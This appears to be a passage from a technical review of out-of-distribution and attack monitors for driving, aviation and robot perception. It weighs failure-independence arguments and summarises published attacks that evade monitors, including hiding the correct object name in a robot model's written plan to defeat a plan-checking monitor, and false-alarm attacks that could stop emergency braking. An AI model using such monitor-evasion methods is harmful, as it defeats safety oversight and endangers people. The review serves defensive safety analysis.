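The simulator ran at 20 frames a second, so blurring every 11th frame affected about two images a second. Transfuser's score of 36 in that test matches the penalty for two collisions with vehicles. Interfuser, which has an additional safety controller, performed better, but its cautious driving also made it run out of time when there was no attack.

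All the scores come from a single route of 1,130 metres, so small differences mean little. Some of the electromagnetic attacks raised Interfuser's score to 100. But the large drops under continuous blur are hard to attribute to chance.

Occasional attacks could be hard to detect for a monitor that combines several frames. If the monitor uses the last ten frames and the attack alters every 11th, the window never contains more than one altered image, and the nine ordinary images would dilute the evidence from it. Sahu and colleagues did not test such a monitor, so this is a prediction.

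In tests on recorded images, two novelty detectors based on kernel principal component analysis, which looks for departures from the usual patterns in image features, identified every blurred image. They put almost all the other images, clean or attacked, into the same group. The features of images with ghost objects or coloured strips overlapped with those of normal images.

The researchers' own detector, AD², compares overlapping views from three cameras at two successive moments. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. However, it was trained on examples of the same three attacks, and the attackers did not know about it, so the result does not show how it would handle other attacks, including ones designed to evade it.

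Sahu and colleagues argue that an adaptive attack would need very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, which background noise makes hard to produce. This argument is reasonable for two of their attacks, but it does not apply to the ghost-object attack, which edits the digital image directly.

### False data from another vehicle

A car can also receive manipulated data from other vehicles. In collaborative perception, vehicles share sensor data so that each can detect objects hidden from its own view. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) studies an attacker who controls one of the participating vehicles. Such an attacker has a valid identity on the network and often a copy of the perception model the other vehicles use.

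The vehicles in this study exchange feature maps, which a network computes from laser scans. The attacker alters its own map so that a real car appears up to half a metre out of place in each frame. Processing a sequence of frames helps the attacker here, because the victim's tracking software combines these shifts into an error of about 1.4 metres, which the software that predicts the other car's path then enlarges to 3 to 5 metres.

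Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on a simulated car that perceived, planned and drove in CARLA. In 12 runs they made a car in the next lane appear to move into the victim's path. The victim braked unnecessarily in nine of them, losing on average about half its speed within a second. In another ten runs they made a stopped car in the victim's lane appear to be outside it. The victim braked late in four of these, and in the worst case it was a tenth of a second from impact and still travelling at 22 km/h.

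The attack was less effective on recordings from real vehicles, where it brought the other car's predicted path within 3 metres of the victim in 7% to 11% of scenarios. On simulated recordings, it did so in 19% to 50% of scenarios, depending on the networks and on what the attacker knew.

With thresholds that allowed 5% false alarms, three existing defences detected only between 4% and 13% of the scenario attacks. An alarm that went off at random 5% of the time would detect 5%. One defence checks for areas where a car's own scan conflicts with the shared result, but it ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 square metres. Another averages differences over roughly 140,000 positions in the feature map, of which the attack changes about 50. The attack's effect is lost in the average, much as the effect of a strange object was lost when SMIRK's monitor examined the whole camera image.

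The researchers' own defence, PoseGuard, compares the feature maps only around objects that could affect the car's next move. It detected 49% to 84% of the scenario attacks and flagged all 22 CARLA runs.

PoseGuard works largely because the attacker amplifies its false features to outweigh those from honest vehicles. An attacker who knows this could leave out the amplification. The researchers tested that simpler version on single frames, with shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres. They counted an attack as successful if the detected box shared more than half of its combined area with the attacker's chosen position:

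| Network and data | Attack success, simple → full | PoseGuard detection, simple → full |
|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, simulated | 42% → 75% | 9% → 96% |
| V2VNet, simulated | 68% → 94% | 15% → 99% |
| CoBEVT, simulated | 62% → 93% | 10% → 98% |
| AttFusion, real | 58% → 76% | 9% → 81% |

The simple attack is somewhat less reliable than the full attack, but PoseGuard almost never detects it. The closed-loop runs used only the full attack, so they do not show whether the simple one would also make a car brake. Still, PoseGuard's high detection rates depend on the attacker not trying to evade it.

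These defences check whether vehicles agree with each other rather than computing a standard OOD score. An OOD monitor would face a similar problem, since a scene with a car shifted half a metre to the left is still ordinary.

### Monitors that check a written plan

Some newer robot controllers are vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output movements. A few write a short plan before acting, and a monitor can compare the plan with the instruction. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) tested such monitors against an adaptive attacker. They used simulated robot arms that moved household objects, and none of the models drove a vehicle.

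In one attack, the researchers replaced the object named in the plan with another. The monitor detected this with an AUROC of 99.6%. When they also hid the correct name elsewhere in the corrupted plan, the AUROC fell to 49.3%, no better than chance. Each version reduced the robot's success rate by about 8 percentage points. In live runs, the monitor flagged 98.9% of the simple attacks and 5.5% of those with the hidden name, compared with 6.3% of normal runs.

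Attacks on the camera image evaded this monitor without special effort. Under FGSM attacks, its AUROC was between 55% and 69%. The model derives both its plan and its movements from the same altered image, so the two agree even when both are wrong.

The researchers also added a second check that uses the Mahalanobis distance to flag unusual movements. Under a PGD attack on the image, the robot completed 49.8% of its tasks, and the combined monitor flagged 27.7% of all runs. The published figures imply that the monitor caught about 40% of the failures and interrupted about 15% of the successes. Detection was even worse when the attack included a penalty for unusual movements.

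Trinh and colleagues counted every flagged run as unsuccessful, so a monitor could only lower the success rate. Their emphasized finding, that no mixture of the two checks raised the rate above that of the unmonitored robot, is therefore weaker evidence against monitoring than it sounds. For a car, stopping before a collision would count as a benefit even if the car did not finish its journey. The drop from 99.6% to 49.3% is the more useful result for driving, because it comes from one small change by an attacker who had read the monitor's rules.

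### Attacks through a real camera

The strongest physical tests are of monitors that check whether an object behaves consistently. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which classifies each object from the size and position of its bounding box over several frames and raises an alarm if the result differs from the detector's label. For example, a person's box is usually tall and narrow and moves more slowly than a car's.

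The researchers assumed an attacker with full knowledge of both the perception system and its monitor, PercepGuard. On a driving dataset, PercepGuard detected up to 99% of ordinary patch attacks with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. An adaptive attacker, who also changed the shape of the bounding boxes, reduced detection to 85.6%. When the researchers gave the monitor the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object, detection in simulated tests rose to 99%. The speeds help because a patch that changes a box's shape cannot easily make a car on a fast road move like a pedestrian.

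PercepGuard was then tested against patches displayed on a moving vehicle with a screen or projector, and it caught 43 of 45 attacks. If the trials were independent, a true miss rate of up to about 13% would be compatible with this result. The 45 attacks included both adaptive and ordinary ones, so the total does not give the miss rate for an attacker who knows the monitor.

PercepGuard can fail if the false movement is plausible. *ControlLoc* (2024) describes a printed-patch attack on both object detection and tracking that makes an object appear to move into or out of the attacked car's lane. A monitor that checks only whether an object labelled as a car moves like one can mistake this for an ordinary lane change.

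*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) presents a monitor for such attacks that locates the parts of each object, such as a car's wheels or a person's limbs, and checks that they are where the tracking software places the object. It detected about 94% of physical attacks by people who did not know about the monitor, and 99.5% of digital attacks. It cannot detect a convincing image of an object that is not there, because the image has the right parts.

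Attacks designed to evade VOGUES worked digitally but failed in physical tests because they needed stronger changes to the scene. The paper gives the extra strength as 30 times in its abstract but 49.9% in its introduction. The failure is still direct evidence that a digital worst case can overstate what an attacker can do through a camera.

Physical attacks are not always weaker. Man and colleagues point out that nobody inspects a car's camera images as it drives, so an attacker does not need to keep the changes small.

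### The missing test

No published experiment appears to test a driving network and an OOD monitor together against an attacker who knows about both and attacks through a real camera. The painted-line attack was simulated and designed without considering the monitor. PercepGuard and VOGUES were tested against physical attacks and attackers who knew about the defense, but neither uses an OOD score. In recent work on traffic signs, *Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows* (Gasimov, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, tests a monitor only on digital attacks and lists adaptive attackers as a limitation and physical patches as future work.

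The result of such a test is hard to predict. A pattern strong enough to mislead the network may look so unusual that it raises the novelty score, and the attacker would have to keep that score low at every distance and angle. But a patch covering a small part of the image may barely affect a score computed from the whole image. The same uncertainty applies to laser scanners, where an attacker would have to produce false points that mislead the network and still resemble a normal scan.

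The test would also have to let the alarm control the vehicle. Cai and Koutsoukos ended each run at the alarm, and Sahu and colleagues applied their detector to recorded images. At 97 km/h, a car with good brakes needs roughly 45 metres to stop on a dry road. A delay of 12 to 21 frames would add 16 to 28 metres, so a correct alarm could still come too late.

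## Whether monitor and network fail independently, tested on aviation

Aviation relies on combinations of components more heavily than driving does. Engineers usually can't show by testing that a single component fails rarely enough, so they add a second one and calculate how rarely both would fail together. The third premise of the safety argument applies the same reasoning to a perception network and its monitor. It holds only if the monitor is no more likely to fail on inputs that the network gets wrong than on other inputs.

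### Why aviation multiplies failure rates

The target rate for a failure that could destroy an aircraft is about one per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain this figure in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulates about 10 million flight hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures, and none of these hundred failures should occur in the life of the fleet, then each may occur only about once in a billion hours.

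Nobody can confirm such a rate directly, because a component would have to run without a failure for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, before engineers could claim it with 95% confidence. Multiplying failure probabilities seems to avoid the need for such a long test. Suppose a system has two components, called channels, and either can bring it to a safe state. If each channel fails on one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the system has to act), and they fail independently, both fail on one demand in a million.

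Experiments with software have repeatedly contradicted the assumption of independence. Programs that separate teams write for the same task tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood and Rushby give the corrected formula:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ_A and θ_B are the probabilities that channels A and B fail on a particular demand. Their covariance is positive when the same demands are hard for both. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on 9% of the hard ones and 0.01% of the rest. Each channel then fails on about one demand in 1,000 overall, but both fail on about one in 12,000, which is 81 times the rate expected if they failed independently.

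A distant runway in haze could be hard for both a perception network and its monitor. The runway covers few pixels, so the network may misplace it, and the error may barely affect the monitor's novelty score. A second channel can still be worth having, though its benefit is hard to quantify. Airbus has long used differently designed software channels in its flight controls, apparently without a critical failure in those systems.

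The product of the two failure probabilities is least accurate when one fault disables both channels, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the aircraft automatically selected the one it rated healthier. The selected computer could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system suppressed its alarm unless both computers had failed. The same mistaken rule for rating a computer healthy had disabled both the fuel control and the monitor.

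### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby looked for a case where multiplying probabilities is valid. Their example was the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of code, and its developers had to show that it fails on no more than one demand in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design faults.

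For the backup, the researchers replaced the usual question of how often it fails with the question of how likely it is to be imperfect. A perfect channel is one that would never fail, however long it operated. This gives

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

Both channels can fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect is fixed by its design, so A's failure on a hard demand is no evidence about it, and the probability that A fails can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect. The researchers cautiously assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

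They then add a term C for faults common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

With C at 1 in 100,000, P_A at 1 in 1,000 and P_B at 1 in 100, the bound is about 2 in 100,000, and common causes account for half of it. If engineers reduced both P_A and P_B to 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the bound would fall only to about 1 in 100,000 because of C. For a monitored aircraft system, the researchers use a similar formula with a term for mechanisms, such as a sensor, that the monitor shares with the component it checks.

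Engineers are rarely certain of either probability. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, account for this by multiplying the claimed limits and adding the doubts. An engineer who is 95% confident that P_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident of the same limit for P_B, can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100 million.

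A learned monitor only partly fits the description of channel B. A box monitor, for example, compares a list of numbers with stored limits, and engineers could prove that its program does this correctly. That would not prove that the network is right whenever the numbers are within the limits. Littlewood and Rushby draw the same distinction. A monitored property matches the event that matters better on some demands than on others, so engineers can measure how reliable the match is but cannot call it perfect.

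They illustrate the difference with American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset, which blanked the cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls. The monitor worked as specified, but the specification was wrong to treat such a reading as faulty, because the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

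An OOD monitor's miss rate measures the same kind of mismatch. One missed error in testing proves that the monitor is imperfect, so P_B is 1 and the bound rises to the network's own error rate, as if there were no monitor. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the analysis to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may fail but only extremely rarely. A monitor that misses 1 error in 100 fails too often to count as quasi-perfect.

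The cautious assumption that an imperfect monitor fails whenever the network does is too pessimistic for natural errors, since such a monitor catches 99 errors in 100. It is about right for a deliberate joint attack, which is designed to make both fail together.

### The joint attack as a common cause

A joint attack succeeds if the attacker finds one change δ that meets a single condition:

f(x + δ) ≠ Ω(x) and s(x + δ) ≤ τ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

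The network's output on the changed input is f(x + δ), and Ω(x) is the correct answer for the original scene. The condition requires only that one such change δ exists. Statistical independence describes how often the monitor and the network fail together, and does not rule out an input on which both fail.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the altered images an attacker can produce misleads the network, 1 in 100 fails to trigger the monitor, and the two failures are independent. Then 1 altered image in 100,000 does both. At the speed of Stoica and colleagues' detector, 100,000 tries take about 18 minutes. An attacker who can use the gradients of both the network and the monitor would normally need far fewer.

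To see the effect on the rate of harm, let a be the share of encounters in which someone presents a joint attack and q the share of those attacks that succeed. The rate of undetected errors becomes

(1 − a) × P(network error) × P(monitor silent | error) + a × q

The next table shows injuries per million encounters, using the earlier illustrative figures: the network errs in 1 encounter in 1,000, the monitor misses 1 error in 100, and 1 undetected error in 10 injures someone. Half of the attacks succeed. The last column shows a system in which the network's natural error rate and the monitor's natural miss rate are both ten times lower.

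| Encounters attacked | Original system | Both natural rates ten times lower |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 | 0.51 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51 | 50 |

The improvement makes the system a hundred times safer when there are no attacks, but it prevents only one injury in six when 1 encounter in 10,000 involves an attack. In that case, the result depends almost entirely on a and q, and very little on the product of the two natural rates.

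In Littlewood and Rushby's terms, a × q is part of the common-cause term. At 1 attack in 10,000, this product is 5 in 100,000, five times the value they suggest for C. It is also harder to estimate than most common causes, because a depends on what people decide to do and could rise sharply in the week after someone publishes a working attack.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of control systems for mobile-phone networks, reaches a similar conclusion about monitors in general. According to the paper, existing guarantees for monitored systems assume that the monitor's measurement error is either zero or random, but an attack on those measurements "changes the failure from a rate into a discontinuity".

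### How much the monitor shares with the network

Engineers can try to lower q by basing the monitor on something an attack on the network does not reach. A monitor that uses the network's activations is the least separate, because it shares the network's camera, image and parameters. An attacker who has the gradient of the network's output can therefore easily obtain the gradient of the monitor's score. Yao and colleagues' attack on medical images evaded several detectors of this kind by keeping the features close to normal.

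The runway study by Dario and colleagues nevertheless relies on this kind of monitor to catch attacks. The researchers class crafted inputs as in-distribution errors, so they do not expect the monitors of position or image statistics to detect them. Only the box monitor remains for that task, and they tested it with five kinds of natural or hardware degradation, each at three strengths, but not with an attack. Ferreira and colleagues expect crafted inputs to fool generic monitors and recommend monitors designed specifically for such inputs.

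An attack on one network may not affect a separate network that uses the same camera, because the second has its own parameters. Evidence from medicine and image benchmarks suggests that attacks transfer unevenly. Finlayson and colleagues' transferred attacks did far more damage on retinal photographs than on skin images, and the detector ATD was much more robust to images crafted for other detectors than to a direct attack. These results matter mainly when the attacker does not know the monitor. An attacker who knows it can optimize a single image against both networks, because both receive the same pixels.

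A different kind of sensor removes this shared path. Changing a camera image does not change a position calculated from satellite signals, so an attacker who wanted to falsify both would need a second attack with different equipment. But in the runway study, the degraded images came with the original position and attitude data, so the monitor that checked only those data could not detect any of the degradation. Independence alone therefore does not make a monitor useful, since one that raised alarms at random would also fail independently of the network.

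The separate sensor helps most when its measurements can contradict the network's output. A physical plausibility check tests for this by comparing the output with what is possible or with what other measurements imply, so an attacker must also make the false output plausible. For example, the driving monitor PercepGuard caught more adaptive attacks in simulation when it received speed measurements as well as the camera's bounding boxes.

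None of these experiments ran the same attack against all four arrangements. The ranking is based on which inputs the attacker can reach and on results from different tasks, so it is better supported as a design principle than as a measured result.

### Taxiing, where navigation can contradict the camera

An aircraft that taxis by camera must estimate its distance from the runway's centreline. Satellite and inertial navigation can estimate that distance without an image, which makes taxiing a favourable case for an independent monitor.

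Cofer, in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a demonstration by engineers at Collins Aerospace, who surrounded a taxiing network with several different monitors. A report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, lists three conditions under which the monitoring can stop the aircraft:

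- Satellite and inertial navigation place the aircraft too far outside its safety margins.
- A conventional image-processing program finds the centreline in a significantly different place from the network.
- A variational autoencoder classifies the image as out of distribution.

The designers did not rely on the autoencoder for safety and described it as "not a trusted component". The other two checks compare the network's behaviour or output with an independent estimate, whereas the autoencoder only checks whether the image resembles the training data.

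According to the website of Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, the demonstration ran on a Boeing taxiing platform with a simulated defect in the learned component, and the monitors intervened and kept the system safe. A simulated defect tests whether the monitors respond to wrong outputs, but not whether one altered image could both mislead the network and keep the camera-based checks from raising an alarm. A pattern painted on the tarmac might do both, since it would also appear in the images that the image-processing program and the autoencoder receive. The navigation check would still limit how far the aircraft could stray.

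*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) reports that a PGD attack on an unprotected taxiing network steered an aircraft in a flight simulator beyond its limit of 10 metres from the centreline. The network estimated the aircraft's position and heading from images reduced to 8 by 16 pixels, and the aircraft moved at 5 metres per second. The attack changed each pixel by at most 0.021, or about five brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

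Their defence does not try to recognize the attack. It assumes that every image may be an attacked one and works in four steps:

1. It considers every original image that an attacker could have turned into the received one by changing each pixel by at most ε.
2. A verification program calculates the range of positions and headings that the network could report for those images, and widens it by the network's normal error.
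3. The filter checks whether the planned steering would keep the aircraft safe from every state in that range, even under the worst disturbance the designers allowed for.
4. If it would not, the filter replaces the steering command with the safest available one.

In the researchers' example, the same attack no longer pushed the aircraft over the limit. Each step took about 0.03 seconds, within the 0.1 seconds available to the controller. The filter has no novelty score for an attacker to lower, and its guarantee does not depend on two components failing independently.

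The guarantee depends on ε, and a sticker that completely changes a few pixels would exceed that limit and void it. The range of possible states must also stay small enough that one steering direction is safe for all of them, which the system has to check as it runs. The 128-pixel input is far smaller than a camera image. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), an earlier taxiing study, also used a small input and network, partly because they might resist pixel changes better and would be quicker to verify. Larger networks take longer to verify, so it is uncertain how soon the method could protect a detector that searches a full-sized image.

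### Landing and traffic detection, where it cannot

Navigation systems cannot detect whether a person is standing on a landing pad. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes flight tests of a network for this task by the German Aerospace Center (DLR). A six-rotor drone stood in for an air taxi, which would have to abort its landing if it found people below. The drone's network looked for mannequins representing those people.

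The drone carried two kinds of monitor. The first used flight sensors to check that the drone was within its ODD: a height of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 metres per second, a camera angle within 10 degrees of vertical, and a position inside a permitted area. The second measured the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image and compared them with the training data. A switch marked the network's output as trustworthy only if neither raised an alarm.

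Twelve flights, some deliberately outside the ODD, produced 6,993 images. The researchers labelled 587 of them by hand and compared the network's results:

| Images | Detections that were correct | Mannequins found |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 74% | 51% |
| Flights within the ODD | 96% | 87% |

The monitor helps keep the network out of conditions it handles badly. But the network still missed 13% of the mannequins within the ODD, and a monitor that checks height, speed, angle and position would not flag those misses. An attack during a normal approach would also take place within the ODD. If someone on the landing pad wore clothes with a pattern that hides people from the detector, all four readings would stay the same.

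The image statistics might help detect some attacks, but the flights tested only a natural kind of fault. For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the picture. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly differed from those of other flights. But the amount of edges never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 without it, so a threshold between those values would have separated the two groups perfectly.

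Blur removes edges across the whole image, while a patterned jacket would affect a small part of it. Cima and colleagues explain the general limitation of monitors that reduce an image to a few statistics. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and such a monitor discards almost all of that information. Abnormal statistics are evidence of an abnormal image, but an abnormal image can also have normal statistics. An attacker can therefore look for a change that misleads the network without changing the statistics.

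Torens and colleagues mention that an attack could block landings, but they did not test one. They also did not use the independent hardware that certification would require. The network and both monitors ran on the same onboard computer, and the image monitor used the same camera as the network. The monitors were not yet connected to the autopilot.

Visual traffic detection, the main example in the EASA and Daedalean report, is harder still. A camera system has to find other aircraft, including those that do not broadcast their position. Cima and colleagues propose three monitors for it. One would check operating conditions such as altitude, speed and time of day. Another would measure brightness and contrast in separate regions of the image, since a dark aircraft can disappear against a dark background even when the image is well lit overall. The third, a learned detector, would look for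 subtler departures from the expected data.

The authors ask engineers to quantify the probability that these monitors miss unfamiliar data, but their chapters on the subject contain a design and a hazard assessment, with no measured detection rates. They classify an unannounced loss of the function when another aircraft poses a threat as "hazardous" if a pilot is on board to look out for it, and as "catastrophic" if the aircraft is autonomous.

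Cima and colleagues doubt that a monitor can contribute much to the safety argument for such a system. A monitor can notice that the network has missed an aircraft only if it can find the aircraft itself, which may take a component as complex as the network. They argue that developers would probably get a more reliable system by putting that complexity into the network instead. They would therefore require a high level of assurance for the network, its tracking software and the OOD monitor together, and would not accept a less rigorously developed network just because it has a monitor.

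Possible attacks are another reason to treat the monitor and the network as one unit. If both receive the same camera image, engineers need to know how often attacks on the pair succeed, and they can measure that only by attacking both at once.

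## Attacks that make the monitor raise false alarms

If a monitor's alarm aborts an aircraft's landing, an attacker can prevent the landing by raising the novelty score of an ordinary scene above the threshold, without misleading the perception network. The harm this causes depends on whether the alarm leads to a safe state, as the fourth premise assumes.

### What an unnecessary alarm costs

The cost of an unnecessary alarm depends on the fallback and on the moment when the alarm occurs:

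| Fallback | Usual cost | When it becomes dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the car | Delay | Fast traffic is close behind |
| Abandoning a landing | Time and fuel for another approach | Fuel or battery is low, or the alarm recurs on every approach |
| Handing control to a human | Interruption | The person is not watching the road |
| Sending a scan for manual reading | A radiologist's time | So many scans arrive that urgent ones wait |
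| Ignoring a detection | None, if the object is harmless | The object is a person |

A milder reaction can make a false alarm less disruptive. Ferreira and colleagues point out that an emergency brake should stop the car for a pedestrian but may only need to slow it slightly for a moving vehicle. Stopping for every object that a laser detects would make the car much less useful.

False alarms are a burden even without an attacker. At ten images a second, a monitor checks 36,000 images an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces 36 alarms an hour before any filtering. Accepting more false alarms does not necessarily stop evasion. In *Better the Devil you Know* (2019), the detector ODIN missed 97.4% of unfamiliar images altered with a budget of ε = 16, although its threshold allowed a 5% false-alarm rate.

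If frames were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would reduce those 36 false alarms an hour to about one in 28,000 hours. But an odd-looking lorry or an attacker's pattern can stay in view for many frames, so this filter offers little protection against a deliberate attack.

### How an alarm could stop SMIRK from braking

In the emergency braking system SMIRK, an alarm from the monitor vetoes braking, so an attacker might be able to prevent braking by triggering a false alarm. This possibility is inferred from the published design, not from a reported incident, and Borg and colleagues did not test it.

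The attacker would make a pedestrian look unfamiliar, for example by supplying a jacket with an unusual pattern. YOLOv5 would still detect the pedestrian, but the autoencoder would reconstruct the pattern badly. Once the reconstruction error exceeded 0.004, SMIRK would reject the detection. Under its rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", it would ignore the pedestrian for the rest of the encounter, and only the driver could brake.

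A small pattern might be enough. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the autoencoder reconstructs an area with an error of 0.3, the squared error there is 0.09. That area would need to cover only about 4.4% of the cropped image to bring the average squared error to 0.004, even if the autoencoder reconstructed the rest perfectly.

Hiding the pedestrian from YOLOv5 would also prevent braking, but the pattern would have to work on every image until it was too late to stop, whereas a false-alarm attack has to work on only one. That image must be the first in which YOLOv5 detects the pedestrian, because SMIRK brakes as soon as a detection passes every check.

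That condition makes the attack harder at high speed. In the verification tests, the monitor rejected correct detections only when the pedestrian was within 50 metres. At 70 km/h, SMIRK first checks a stationary pedestrian at about 78 metres, so the pattern would have to work at a distance where the monitor rejected no correct detections in those tests. Below 45 km/h, the first check happens within 50 metres. Letting later images overturn a rejection would make the attack harder at any speed, but it would also give SMIRK more chances to brake for a harmless object.

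Which attack is more dangerous depends on what the alarm does. In the CARLA experiment by Guerin and colleagues, an alarm causes braking, so a false-alarm attack would stop the car for no reason, while an evasion attack would let it continue after a perception error. In SMIRK, a false-alarm attack could prevent necessary braking, and an evasion attack could cause ghost braking by making a harmless object pass as a familiar pedestrian.

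### The threshold dilemma

Lowering the threshold τ makes evasion harder but false alarms easier to force. Suppose an attacker can move any novelty score up or down by as much as Δ. To catch an evasion attack, τ must be lower than the unfamiliar image's score minus Δ. To resist a false-alarm attack, τ must be at least the familiar image's score plus Δ. One threshold can do both only if

s(unfamiliar) − s(familiar) > 2Δ

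The next table returns to the earlier example of ten acceptable images and five that should raise an alarm, with Δ = 0.1. The arrows show the change from no attack to an attack:

| Threshold τ | Misses under evasion attack | False alarms under false-alarm attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0 → 0 of 5 | 7 → 9 of 10 |
| 0.27 | 0 → 1 of 5 | 5 → 7 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 2 → 3 of 5 | 1 → 2 of 10 |
| 0.65 | 3 → 4 of 5 | 0 → 1 of 10 |

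A threshold of 0.17 defeats every evasion attack, but seven of the ten acceptable images then raise an alarm even when nobody is attacking.

An attacker could also trigger repeated false alarms to persuade the operator to raise the threshold or switch the monitor off, which would make a later evasion attack easier. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes an "underconfidence attack" with a similar aim. The attack makes every prediction look unreliable so that people or other software disregard the system's output.

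### Experiments that raised scores on ordinary images

Moving the threshold does not change how far an attacker can shift the scores, but training can. *HALO* compared seven detectors with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, using PGD to change each pixel by at most eight brightness levels. The table shows the AUROC of four of them when the unfamiliar images were photographs of places:

| Detector | No attack | False-alarm attack | Evasion attack | Both attacks |
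|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 93.2% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 96.8% | 5.2% | 59.2% | 0.0% |
| TRADES | 78.1% | 64.1% | 64.0% | 49.2% |
| HALO | 89.7% | 74.9% | 74.6% | 55.0% |

Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be unsure about examples of unfamiliar images, but does not train it on attacks. After the false-alarm attack, its AUROC was 0.5%, too low for any threshold to be useful. Any threshold that let half of the attacked familiar images pass would have caught at most about 1% of the unfamiliar images, which were unaltered.

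ATOM's training includes attacks on unfamiliar images but not on familiar ones. It partly resisted evasion but failed almost completely against false-alarm attacks, so a developer who tested only evasion would have missed its main weakness. HALO trains on both kinds of attack and resisted each about equally well, but did only slightly better than chance when both occurred together.

Raising a monitor's score can take a smaller change to the image than changing the predicted class, because the image doesn't have to cross the boundary between two classes. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that shifts the pixels to lower the network's confidence when the prediction is correct and to raise it when the prediction is wrong. If a shift would change the predicted class, the attack tries a smaller one. The network's accuracy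 therefore stays the same, and checking accuracy alone won't reveal the attack.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested the attack on ImageNet classifiers, both with full access to the target and with substitute networks. Under the strongest version, about 20% of one classifier's most confident predictions were wrong. That figure reflects both lowered confidence in correct answers and raised confidence in wrong ones, so it is not a false-alarm rate. The attacker needs to know the correct answer for each image.

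An attacker who only wants false alarms can raise the network's uncertainty on every input, which does not require knowing the correct answers. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that uses a network's uncertainty to decide whether a patient's data are sufficient for a diagnosis. An attacker who raised that uncertainty could overload the hospital with unnecessary tests.

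Ledda and colleagues argue that ordinary adversarial training also narrows the range of uncertainty an attacker can produce. Results for TRADES, which trains the classifier to give similar answers for an image and its altered versions, partly support this. TRADES resisted false-alarm attacks far better than outlier exposure did, but its AUROC without an attack was 15 percentage points lower. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) adds that a network can become more accurate under attack but worse at ranking its predictions by uncertainty, so better accuracy on attacked images is not enough evidence of a better monitor.

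All these experiments altered digital images, and none connected the detector to a vehicle.

### How many false alarms a system can afford

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated the false-alarm rate at which a monitor stops being worth using. They simulated robot arms that moved objects, with no attacker. An alarm made the robot stop, reset and try again. This saved time if the attempt was going to fail and wasted time if it was going to succeed. The break-even false-alarm rate is

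f* = p / (1 − p) × d × c × (T − t) / K

Here p is the share of attempts that fail, d is the share of those failures that the monitor detects, and c is the cost of one time step. A failed attempt lasts T steps, the alarm comes at step t, and K is the extra cost of a false alarm.

In one test, 13.7% of attempts failed, and the monitor detected 88% of those failures, on average 87 steps before the time limit. Using the monitor was better than having none only if it raised false alarms in less than 1.01% of successful attempts. The researchers had set its threshold to allow 5%, but the rate on new data was 7.25%. For an ideal detector that recognized every failure immediately, the limit would be 2.0% to 3.3%. An attacker who forced needless resets more often than that would make even the ideal detector worse than no monitor.

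These limits are low partly because of the penalties the researchers chose. They made a reset count as much as ten typical successful attempts, and every failure was a timeout, so an early alarm could save only time. Preventing a car collision has a much larger benefit, so more false alarms are acceptable in a car.

In a gentler fallback, the robot paused, put down any object it was holding, pulled back and continued. This also helped, reducing the extra penalty for acting on the alarms by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4, although in the two main tests no monitor was clearly better than never intervening. The manoeuvre could also do harm. With it, the number of failed attempts that the robot could still have rescued rose from 14 to 33 out of 66 in one main test, but fell from 51 to 41 out of 87 with a deliberately weakened robot.

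### Designing the fallback with the monitor

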